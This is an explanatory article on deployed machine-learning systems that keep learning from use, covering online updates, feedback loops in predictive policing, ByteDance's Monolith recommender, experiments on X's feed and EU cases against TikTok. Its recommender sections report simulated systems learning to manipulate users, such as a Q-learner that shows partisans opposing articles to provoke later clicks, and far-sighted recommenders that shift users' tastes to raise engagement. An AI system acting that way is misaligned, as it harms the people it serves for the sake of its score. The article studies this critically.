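# Deployed systems that run continuously and learn from use: recommenders, alarms, robots and assistants, and the safety questions they raise

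## What it means for a deployed system to keep running and keep learning

A deployed system is one that people use for its real purpose, outside the laboratory or company that built it, such as a video feed, a chatbot, a hospital alarm or the software that steers a robot. Many deployed systems now contain a machine-learning model. The behaviour of such a model comes mostly from its weights, a large set of numbers, and only slightly from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights are set during training, when a program shows the model examples, measures how wrong its outputs are and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

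Most chatbot makers leave a model's weights unchanged until the next version, but some recommender operators update theirs within minutes of a viewer's click. The results of a safety test apply only to the weights that were tested, so they go out of date once the weights change.

### Running and learning

Continuous operation and learning from use are separate properties, and a deployed system can have either without the other. Continuous operation means running without a natural end point. Learning from use means that data from the system's own operation change its weights. Discussions of these systems often mix up the two, probably because the best-known always-on systems, the recommenders behind video and shopping feeds, do both.

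A deployed system can run continuously, learn from use, do both or do neither. A video feed that serves viewers around the clock while training on their clicks does both. A security camera with a fixed image-recognition model runs day and night for years but learns nothing. A game-playing program learns without running continuously if it plays one match, adjusts its weights to the result and shuts down. A language model that answers a single question from fixed weights and then stops does neither.

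The camera can become less accurate even though its weights never change, because the owner plants a tree, the lens yellows, or winter coats change the outline of a person. Engineers call this drift, meaning a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. The game program has a different problem. It changes as it learns, so by match fifty it is no longer the program that somebody inspected before match one. When a system both runs continuously and learns from use, its mistakes can become training data and the training can produce further mistakes, without the pause in which a person would ordinarily check it.

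### Three ways to update a model

An operator can keep the model frozen, so that its weights do not change while it is in use. The operator can instead retrain it periodically, by collecting data from use, training a new version on them and releasing it as a separate step. A third option is online learning, in which the model learns from new data as they arrive, while still in service.

Most large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do not change as people use them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual process. The developer trains the model, freezes its weights, tests it and serves it to users. Conversations with users don't alter the model. To make use of what users said, the developer gathers their feedback, trains a new model, tests it and replaces the old one.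 The essay's running example is an imaginary coding assistant whose training ended in January. It has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake however often a programmer corrects it.

Freezing a system has that drawback, but it is meant to ensure that users get the same system the testers examined. Outsiders mostly have to take this on trust. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a review of public documentation from 13 providers, found none that let a reader trace a published safety test all the way to the system in service.

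Developers can retrain a model from scratch or update its existing weights. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, incremental updates are quick but risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model had learned. A full rebuild on old and new data takes more computing but can remove biases that have built up over many small updates. Many organisations therefore combine the two, rebuilding every month or year and making small updates in between when something is urgent.

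A model can forget important things as it keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that what a chatbot has learned about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing protecting it. This is why the textbook insists on keeping old versions. A saved version, or checkpoint, allows a rollback, which is a return to an earlier model, but this helps only if someone notices that an update has caused harm.

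Periodic retraining and online learning differ partly in how often the model is updated, and a team that retrains every hour is not far from one that updates on every click. But periodic retraining produces a candidate model that a person or an automatic test can reject before release, while online learning puts each update into service immediately and any checking comes afterwards.

### Remembering is not the same as changing weights

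A chatbot can greet a returning user by name without any change to its weights. Usually, the software around the model has stored the name in a note and adds that note to the model's input. If the note is deleted, the chatbot no longer greets the user by name. Document lookup, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, works in the same way. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the input.

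A change to the weights is much harder to undo. Training spreads what the model learns across many weights that also serve other purposes, and the changed weights affect its answers to every user. According to the Oxford essay, an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does remove the pattern, along with everything else the model has learned since then.

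Memory can still cause harm. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts memory features, and even adaptation within a single conversation, as continual learning because they let behaviour shift after release. The paper notes that both are already widely used, while changing weights after deployment is still being researched. This broad grouping seems right for judging whether an assistant will behave next month as it did in the test, but where a bad lesson is stored matters a great deal to someone who has to undo it.

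### The online update in symbols

Online learning usually rests on one short formula, the gradient step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(zₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ (theta) stands for all the weights at step t, and θₜ₊₁ for the weights after the update. The latest piece of data is zₜ, such as a video and how long someone watched it. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the current weights fit that data. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size, η (eta), sets how far it moves.

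A model with a single weight, θ, might predict delivery times at θ minutes per kilometre. If the weight is 3 and the trip is 4 kilometres, the model predicts 12 minutes, but suppose the driver takes 16. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (12 − 16) × 4 = −32. A step size of 0.01 raises the weight to 3.32, so the prediction for the next trip of the same length is 13.28 minutes. The update would be the same if the driver was slow because of a stop for lunch, since the formula has no term for whether the latest data were typical or honestly reported.

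A larger step lets a system follow drift faster but also gives every fluke more influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt (2026) studies a simple case in which the system updates after every observation and releases the result immediately. Hardt proves that the weights settle if the steps shrink on a suitable schedule. With a constant step, the proof guarantees only that the weights end up hovering around the right values, at an average distance whose upper limit grows with the step. An operator whose world keeps drifting cannot let the steps shrink to nothing, and so has to accept some hovering.

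### When the data depend on the model

Deployed systems often change the world they learn from, but the usual mathematics of learning treats each zₜ as a sample from a world the model doesn't affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Their opening example is a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, and a default then appears to confirm the prediction. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, observe that when a traffic forecast shows a road as clear, drivers may switch to it and fill it.

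Both are feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data on which its operators later train or judge it. Perdomo and colleagues model these loops by replacing the standard theory's fixed data distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that appears once a model with weights θ is in use. D(θ) covers only the drift that the model itself causes, not drift from outside events such as a recession or a new motorway.

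In repeated retraining, the operator deploys a model, collects the data that appear under it, finds the weights that fit those data best, deploys the new weights and starts again. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged: θ* is stable if no other weights have a lower average loss on data from D(θ*).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point from any starting model if three conditions hold: the loss is bowl-shaped with a definite curvature, so that there is one best answer and the loss grows with distance from it; the loss is smooth, so that a small change in the data changes the gradient only slightly; and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. If ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, β the smoothness and γ the curvature, the last condition requires ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining then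 multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

However, a stable model is not always the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and rises by a quarter of a point for each further point of forecast. Retraining moves the forecast to 70, 75 and then 76.25 per cent, and it settles at about 76.7 per cent, where it matches the true chance. Yet a forecast of 90 per cent has a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then only 80 per cent, but it also makes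 the result more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a platform can reach a low error, which they call learning and steering. It can learn by fitting its model to people's existing tastes, or steer by moving people towards behaviour that better suits its objective. They liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arrive there give no reason to change the model. An operator who looks only at prediction error on fresh data can't tell whether the model fits tastes people already had or has changed their behaviour.

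The 2020 theorem also requires the system's influence to be mild, which is hardly true of a platform that decides what people see. Hardt's newer paper deals with strong influence, using watch time as the example. How long people watch a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform gives prominent places to videos with high predictions. Suppose quality alone accounts for 2 minutes, and every predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of real watching. Starting from a prediction of zero, plain retraining gives predictions of 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, which keep growing without limit.

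As a remedy, Hardt analyses regularisation, in which the operator adds a penalty on large predictions to the loss. With a penalty of strength 2, each new prediction is (2 + 1.5 × the last one) ÷ 3. The predictions run 0.67, 1, 1.17 and settle at 1.33. For a worse video, worth 1 minute by itself, they settle at 0.67. Both final predictions are a third of the actual watch time, which is 4 minutes for the better video, but they rank the videos correctly and keep the right ratio between them.

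That is more reassuring than the older theory, but it depends on assumptions that a real system may break. Some part of the outcome has to be independent of the model, and the system must keep collecting data on everything. It may show some videos far more often than others, but it can't stop showing any of them completely.

### Two police districts

Police patrol forecasts can break both assumptions. Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. PredPol, the best-known product, uses mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks, so a recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same area. Officers go where the forecast is high, and what they find there is added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the consequences of this feedback.

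In a simplified example, two districts have equal crime, but by chance District A has 11 past records and District B has 10. Each day the department sends its one patrol to the district with more records, and the patrol records one incident there. After 100 days, A has 111 records and B still has 10. A's share of the records has risen from 52 to 92 per cent, even though crime in the two districts is still equal and every record is accurate. Because the patrol never visits B, it never records the incidents there that could correct the forecast.

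Sending patrols in proportion to the records, so that A starts with 11 chances in 21, only partly fixes the problem. Ensign and colleagues model this rule as an urn with balls of two colours. When a draw finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If crime is equal in both districts, the counts no longer run away, but they don't reliably settle at an equal split either. A district with 60 per cent of the patrols makes about 60 per cent of the discoveries, so any split tends to persist. A's long-run share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. For counts of 11 and 10, it averages 52 per cent with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Two cities with the same crime might therefore end up with shares near 40 and 65 per cent.

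The proportional rule also creates a runaway feedback loop when crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues consider two districts, one where a visit uncovers crime 10 per cent of the time and one where it does so 11 per cent of the time. They prove that all patrols eventually go to the second district, although a split in proportion to crime would be about 48 to 52.

Their correction filters the data that goes into the forecasting program without changing the program itself. If a district gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the department discards 90 per cent of the incidents that patrols discover there, and only 10 per cent of those from the other district. If both districts have equal crime, the remaining records arrive at equal rates, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The department can also keep every record and weight it inversely to the patrol share, as survey statisticians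 do with groups they have sampled too heavily. In effect, the forecast then follows the crime found per visit, so each district needs at least some patrols. Under the rule that sent every patrol to A, the filter would discard all the new records and the counts would stay at 11 and 10.

Calls from residents help, because people report crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. These calls correspond to the model-independent signal in Hardt's theory. Ensign and colleagues tested their effect using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the patrols divided between the two busiest districts, the busiest should have received 56.7 per cent. When the simulation used only what patrols discovered, that district ended up with all of them. When discoveries and residents' reports have equal weight, their formula gives it about 60 per cent, which is closer but still too high. They also simulated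 PredPol, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run, and filtering the discoveries brought them close to the correct split.

These results come from a model that assumes officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues concede that their correction might fail otherwise. The model also leaves out deterrence, which is much of the reason for patrols. At a National Academies workshop, a speaker described an early tool that marked high-risk squares, 500 feet on a side, where police might park a car to deter new crimes. If this works, deterrence offsets part of the feedback loop, and the records start to understate the risk in well-patrolled places.

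By 2026 forecasting of this kind had largely disappeared from American policing as a separate product, according to Jillian Snider's review for the R Street Institute, *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the software, renamed Geolitica, was right less than 1 per cent of the time in Plainfield, New Jersey. SoundThinking has since absorbed Geolitica's clients and now includes prediction in a wider set of police software.

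Britain, by contrast, is expanding police use of crime maps. The Home Office announced in *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* that it has given 27 police forces maps marking knife-crime hotspots down to 0.1 square kilometres. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* describes plans for a real-time crime map of England and Wales by 2030. Among place-based methods, the R Street Institute review finds the best evidence for risk terrain modelling, which forecasts from features whose locations patrols don't change, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings.

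## ByteDance's video recommender, updated every minute

Short-video apps have a strong reason to use online learning, because a viewer's interests can change within a single sitting. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, describe in detail a recommender built for this in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). The recommender learns from clicks as they arrive and passes the changes to the live service about once a minute. The engineers argue that a person's enthusiasm for a topic can change in a minute, whereas patterns in language and images barely change over centuries.

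### From a click to the live model

Monolith predicts how likely a user is to click, like or buy a particular item. Most of its weights are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a single thing, such as a user or a video. An embedding changes only when the thing it represents appears in the training data. The remaining weights belong to a neural network, shared by all users, that takes the embeddings as input and produces the predictions. The whole model usually takes up several terabytes.

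Recommenders often save memory by letting unrelated users or videos share an embedding, which mixes up what the model has learned about each of them. Monolith gives each user and video its own embedding and saves memory in other ways. It creates an embedding only after a user or video has appeared a certain number of times, and it deletes embeddings that have gone unused for a set period. If a user returns after being away that long, the system has to learn about them again.

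Suppose someone likes a cooking video. One data stream records the like, and another records the features, meaning the information about the viewer and the video that went into the recommendation. A program called the joiner matches the two by a key unique to that request and produces a training example. People may take days to buy something they saw in a feed, so the joiner keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk in case the viewer acts later.

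Most recommendations get no response, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones. Without a correction, the model would overestimate how often people click. If 2 per cent of recommendations lead to a click and the system keeps one in ten of the rest, clicks make up about 17 per cent of the training data. The odds of a click in that data are ten times too high, so the live system divides the predicted odds by ten before using them.

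A training server reads each example from a queue and applies a gradient step. It runs on different machines from the ones that answer users, so recommendations don't change until the new weights are copied to the live servers. Those servers can't stop work to receive several terabytes of weights, and holding the old and new models together would need twice the memory. Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer and copies only those, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers, change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes. The shared network changes much more slowly, so Monolith copies it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

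The live model combines embeddings about a minute old with a shared network up to a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of accuracy from the mismatch. They describe no step at which a person or an automatic test could reject an update before it reached users.

### What the speed is worth

Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen advertisement that somebody clicked a higher score than a randomly chosen one that somebody ignored. A model that guesses gets 50 per cent and a perfect one gets 100. AUC doesn't measure whether people were glad they clicked.

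Their public test uses seven days of ads and clicks, recorded in order by the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and then simulated online learning on the last two, which they cut into 10, 50 or 100 pieces to give an update roughly every 5 hours, every hour or every 30 minutes. The model predicted the clicks in each piece, trained on that piece and passed its new weights to the serving copy before the next one. The average AUC was 79.66 per cent with 5-hour updates, 79.78 with hourly ones and 79.80 with half-hourly ones. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.4.

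Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible, but their figures support this only weakly. The total gain is less than 0.4 points, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from updating every 5 hours instead of not at all. Shortening the interval from an hour to 30 minutes adds 0.02 points. The Criteo test is a good argument for updating several times a day, but we can infer little from it about updating every minute, an interval it didn't include.

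The gains look far more impressive in the live test, where online training beat batch training on one of ByteDance's production advertising models every day for seven days, by between 14.0 and 18.1 per cent. But Liu and colleagues publish only the percentages, not the AUC scores behind them or the age of the batch model's training data. Ads come and go quickly, so a batch model that had missed the latest ones would be easy to beat.

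They also had to decide how often to save a full copy of the training servers' weights. They expected updates every minute to require frequent copies, but were surprised to find that one a day was enough. If 1,000 servers hold the model and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. For a service with 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day's feedback from 15,000 of them.

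That reasoning covers broken machines, but not a harmful lesson that the model learned correctly from bad data. With daily copies, an engineer could undo such a lesson only by rolling back to the copy from the night before. The copies also wouldn't show an investigator which version of the model a particular viewer got at three in the afternoon.

### What is documented about TikTok itself

Liu and colleagues name one product, BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses. They never mention TikTok. Short videos are among their examples, so TikTok plausibly uses something similar, but this is an inference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 press report that described TikTok's algorithm as predicting how long users would watch a video and whether they would like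 it or comment. That description doesn't cover how often the model's weights change.

Later accounts mostly concern who controls the algorithm. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance announced a joint venture, TikTok USDS, in January 2026 to meet American demands that it divest the app or face a ban. The terms Fortune (2025) had described the previous September would give the venture a licensed copy of the recommendation algorithm. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted in *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?*, said it was unclear whether ByteDance had transferred the algorithm, licensed it or kept control.

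According to the announcement, which the investment firm Silver Lake has posted, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data. That could mean one rebuild followed by updates every minute, or a new version every few months. The Monolith design has no obvious place for the promised testing. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office released a letter with the complaint that TikTok USDS had published little more about the retraining, and no timetable or progress report.

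### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

A recommender may raise its score by steering people as well as by learning their tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it. Whether this happens depends partly on whether the training method can detect that steering raises the score.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this question with small experiments. In the paper's terms, an incentive to shift users is present if shifting them would improve the system's score, and hidden if the system would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Online learning like Monolith's would seem to keep the incentive hidden, because each gradient step fits the click that has just arrived, and the formula has no term for whether today's recommendation makes tomorrow's viewer more predictable.

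Krueger and colleagues show that this protection can disappear when somebody adds a layer of selection on top. In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own past. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should always defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did.

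They then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings a little. A learner that tended to cooperate had usually cooperated in the previous round, so it collected the extra point and scored well at selection. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner's objective covered only the present round. Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

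Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender works on the same principle. Showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Over 20 runs, selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Selection increased the shift only in learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy, and reduced it in learners below that level. The researchers stress that they built the shift into the simulation and found that selection can amplify it.

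They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its own earlier actions. It worked in the games, apart from some lapses in small populations, but did not work well in the news recommender.

Real companies carry out a similar selection by hand. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms test competing ranking algorithms to find the ones that keep users coming back. A team that runs several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best retention is selecting for delayed effects on users, whatever each version's training objective. This selection could favor versions of a Monolith-style model that change their users, even if each version is trained only on immediate results.

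Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that such a system can learn to manipulate viewers' opinions to get more clicks later. A recommendation can lead directly to a click, as the designers intend, or it can change the viewer's opinions, which then affect later clicks. The reward is the same either way. The system can learn to do this without observing opinions, because it only has to detect that certain recommendations tend to come before a run of clicks.

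Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. To test for this, they simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Their "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking anything else. They programmed partisan users to react against the other side, so that each article from the opposing source makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

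A Q-learning recommender learned to use this reaction. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist, whose clicking it could not influence, it recommended what that user already liked.

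Oddly, the strategy collected only about as much reward as a crude rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept producing manipulation when a nearly harmless policy would have done about as well. But it also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a platform could forbid the manipulation and lose little reward.

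Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to estimate the loss from such a restriction. In the simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users start clustered around 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. They compared a short-sighted recommender with one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction.

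The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then trained another far-sighted version with equal weight on all three scores. This penalised it for changing users' tastes in ways that would not have happened otherwise.

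| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes it could easily satisfy. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted version shifted users in the same direction but less far, so avoiding long-term objectives reduces the problem without removing it. The penalty largely fixed the problem, but engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised far-sighted version. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though a platform might disagree.

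A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, as researchers can in a simulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on 7,500 records of past interactions to predict how tastes would change under a recommender not yet deployed. The model ranked the far-sighted versions correctly but overrated the bad one, scoring it 1.28 by users' original tastes when the true figure was −0.08. The method also needs a fixed version to assess before release, and a recommender updated every minute doesn't have one.

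### Experiments on real feeds

The users in these simulations change because researchers programmed them to. Evidence about real people comes from experiments on Twitter, now called X. They test ranking rules, and none compares a feed whose model keeps learning with one whose model is frozen. They can show whether a feed changes people, which is an assumption of the theory.

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm would have shown 806 users in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Each user rated up to ten posts from each feed without knowing which was which. The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also said that these posts left them feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17. (By convention, researchers regard 0.2 as a small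 effect and 0.5 as a medium one.)

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they valued its political posts less than those in the plain feed. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what people say they want. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the posts that users said they valued. It contained less hostility, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. These results come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether any change in feeling lasts.

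Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, followed 1,256 users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and flagged any post with at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

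A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their control group. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. The changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

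Two of their other observations count against the simulations. Neither treatment significantly affected time spent, reposts or likes, so the experiment gives no sign that making users more hostile would increase engagement. They also note that in earlier field experiments, seeing more from the other party increased polarisation in some cases and decreased it in others. Real partisan users therefore won't necessarily show the backlash that Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed into their simulated ones.

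The largest of the three experiments tested X's own algorithm as deployed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

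That last result doesn't contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who moved only hostile posts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues switched a whole ranking rule on or off. Hostile posts can evidently affect how people feel about the other party, even though X's rule in 2023 as a whole had no detectable effect on those feelings.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People newly exposed to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already added. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that replacing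 the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no effect on political attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed respond differently from other users. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using that feed, which people on X have to select deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

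If their explanation is right, rollback can't fully undo a recommender's updates. An engineer can restore yesterday's weights, but the accounts that people followed because of today's weights stay on users' follow lists, and the restored model then learns from those lists.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a recommender increases engagement by changing people. Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement and opinions both changed when the algorithm was turned on, but not that the change in opinions caused the change in engagement. To isolate the effect of online learning, a platform would have to give some users a model that keeps learning and others a frozen copy, and measure how the users change as well as what they click.

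ByteDance's live test came close to that design, but Liu and colleagues report only how accurate the model's predictions were. The online model's advantage was 14.4 per cent on the first day and 15.2 per cent on the last, without rising steadily. That advantage should have grown if the model had been making people more predictable, although a week of advertisements is a short time to detect such an effect.

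## The European and American cases over what feeds do to their users

Regulators and courts have acted without waiting for such an experiment. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman 6 million dollars in a case against Meta and YouTube, whose services she blamed for her depression and anxiety. In November the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, accused TikTok of drawing users into streams of videos that can damage their mental health. Both cases are about how a company designed its service, so neither requires anyone to work out which version of a model showed a user a particular video, which might be impossible with a recommender that changes every minute.

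### The Commission's first findings against TikTok

The Commission is enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic" risks their services create, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that this assessment must cover how a recommender's design affects those risks. Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective countermeasures. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, note that the term "addictive design" doesn't appear in the DSA, so the Commission has to argue from general duties like these.

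The European Commission opened a single case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, covering several complaints. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission reached preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data in October 2025, and closed the part on advertising that December after TikTok made binding commitments. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides.

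The findings of 6 February 2026 covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. The Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. Among other changes, it wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective screen breaks. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok's spokesperson called this picture of the platform "categorically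 false and entirely meritless".

On 24 July the Commission charged TikTok with failing to protect the privacy of minors. According to *EU charges TikTok with failing to protect children’s privacy under the DSA* (2026), users aged 13 to 15 could easily make a private account public, and anyone online could see the accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds, even without a TikTok login. TikTok replied that it makes accounts private by default for everyone under 18, which seems to conflict with the Commission's account of the older group. An investigator can check a default setting by opening an account, but the feed is harder to examine because it differs between users and changes as each of them watches.

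### The "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary findings on the feed itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* alleges that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more videos of that type TikTok recommends. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and describes it as harmful when the repeated theme is, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. If a user lingers on weight-loss videos because they are upsetting, the system counts the viewing time as interest and recommends more.

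This feedback loop doesn't depend on online learning. A model with frozen weights could produce the same loop if it took each user's recent viewing as an input, so freezing the weights wouldn't be a remedy. The Commission also doesn't have to show that TikTok changed anyone's tastes, because a user who was already interested in dieting may still suffer from seeing several hundred videos about it.

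Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported that officials said they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. A single video of this kind may be harmless, so removing individual videos would not address the complaint. The investigators went through some 20,000 videos and consulted mental health professionals and specialists in system design.

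TikTok had already identified part of the problem. In its 2025 risk report, it calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content" and accepts that they may harm well-being even when each one is within the rules. Isola criticises TikTok for then giving a single rating to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Readers cannot tell from these ratings how much of the risk comes from the recommender, or how often one upsetting video leads to another.

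The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. Even a limit of one in ten would let through about 27 videos a day on the same theme, or more than 800 a month, assuming half a minute per video and the average use of 137 minutes a day given by Negreiro and Anaç. As evidence for its medium rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that removal figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits.

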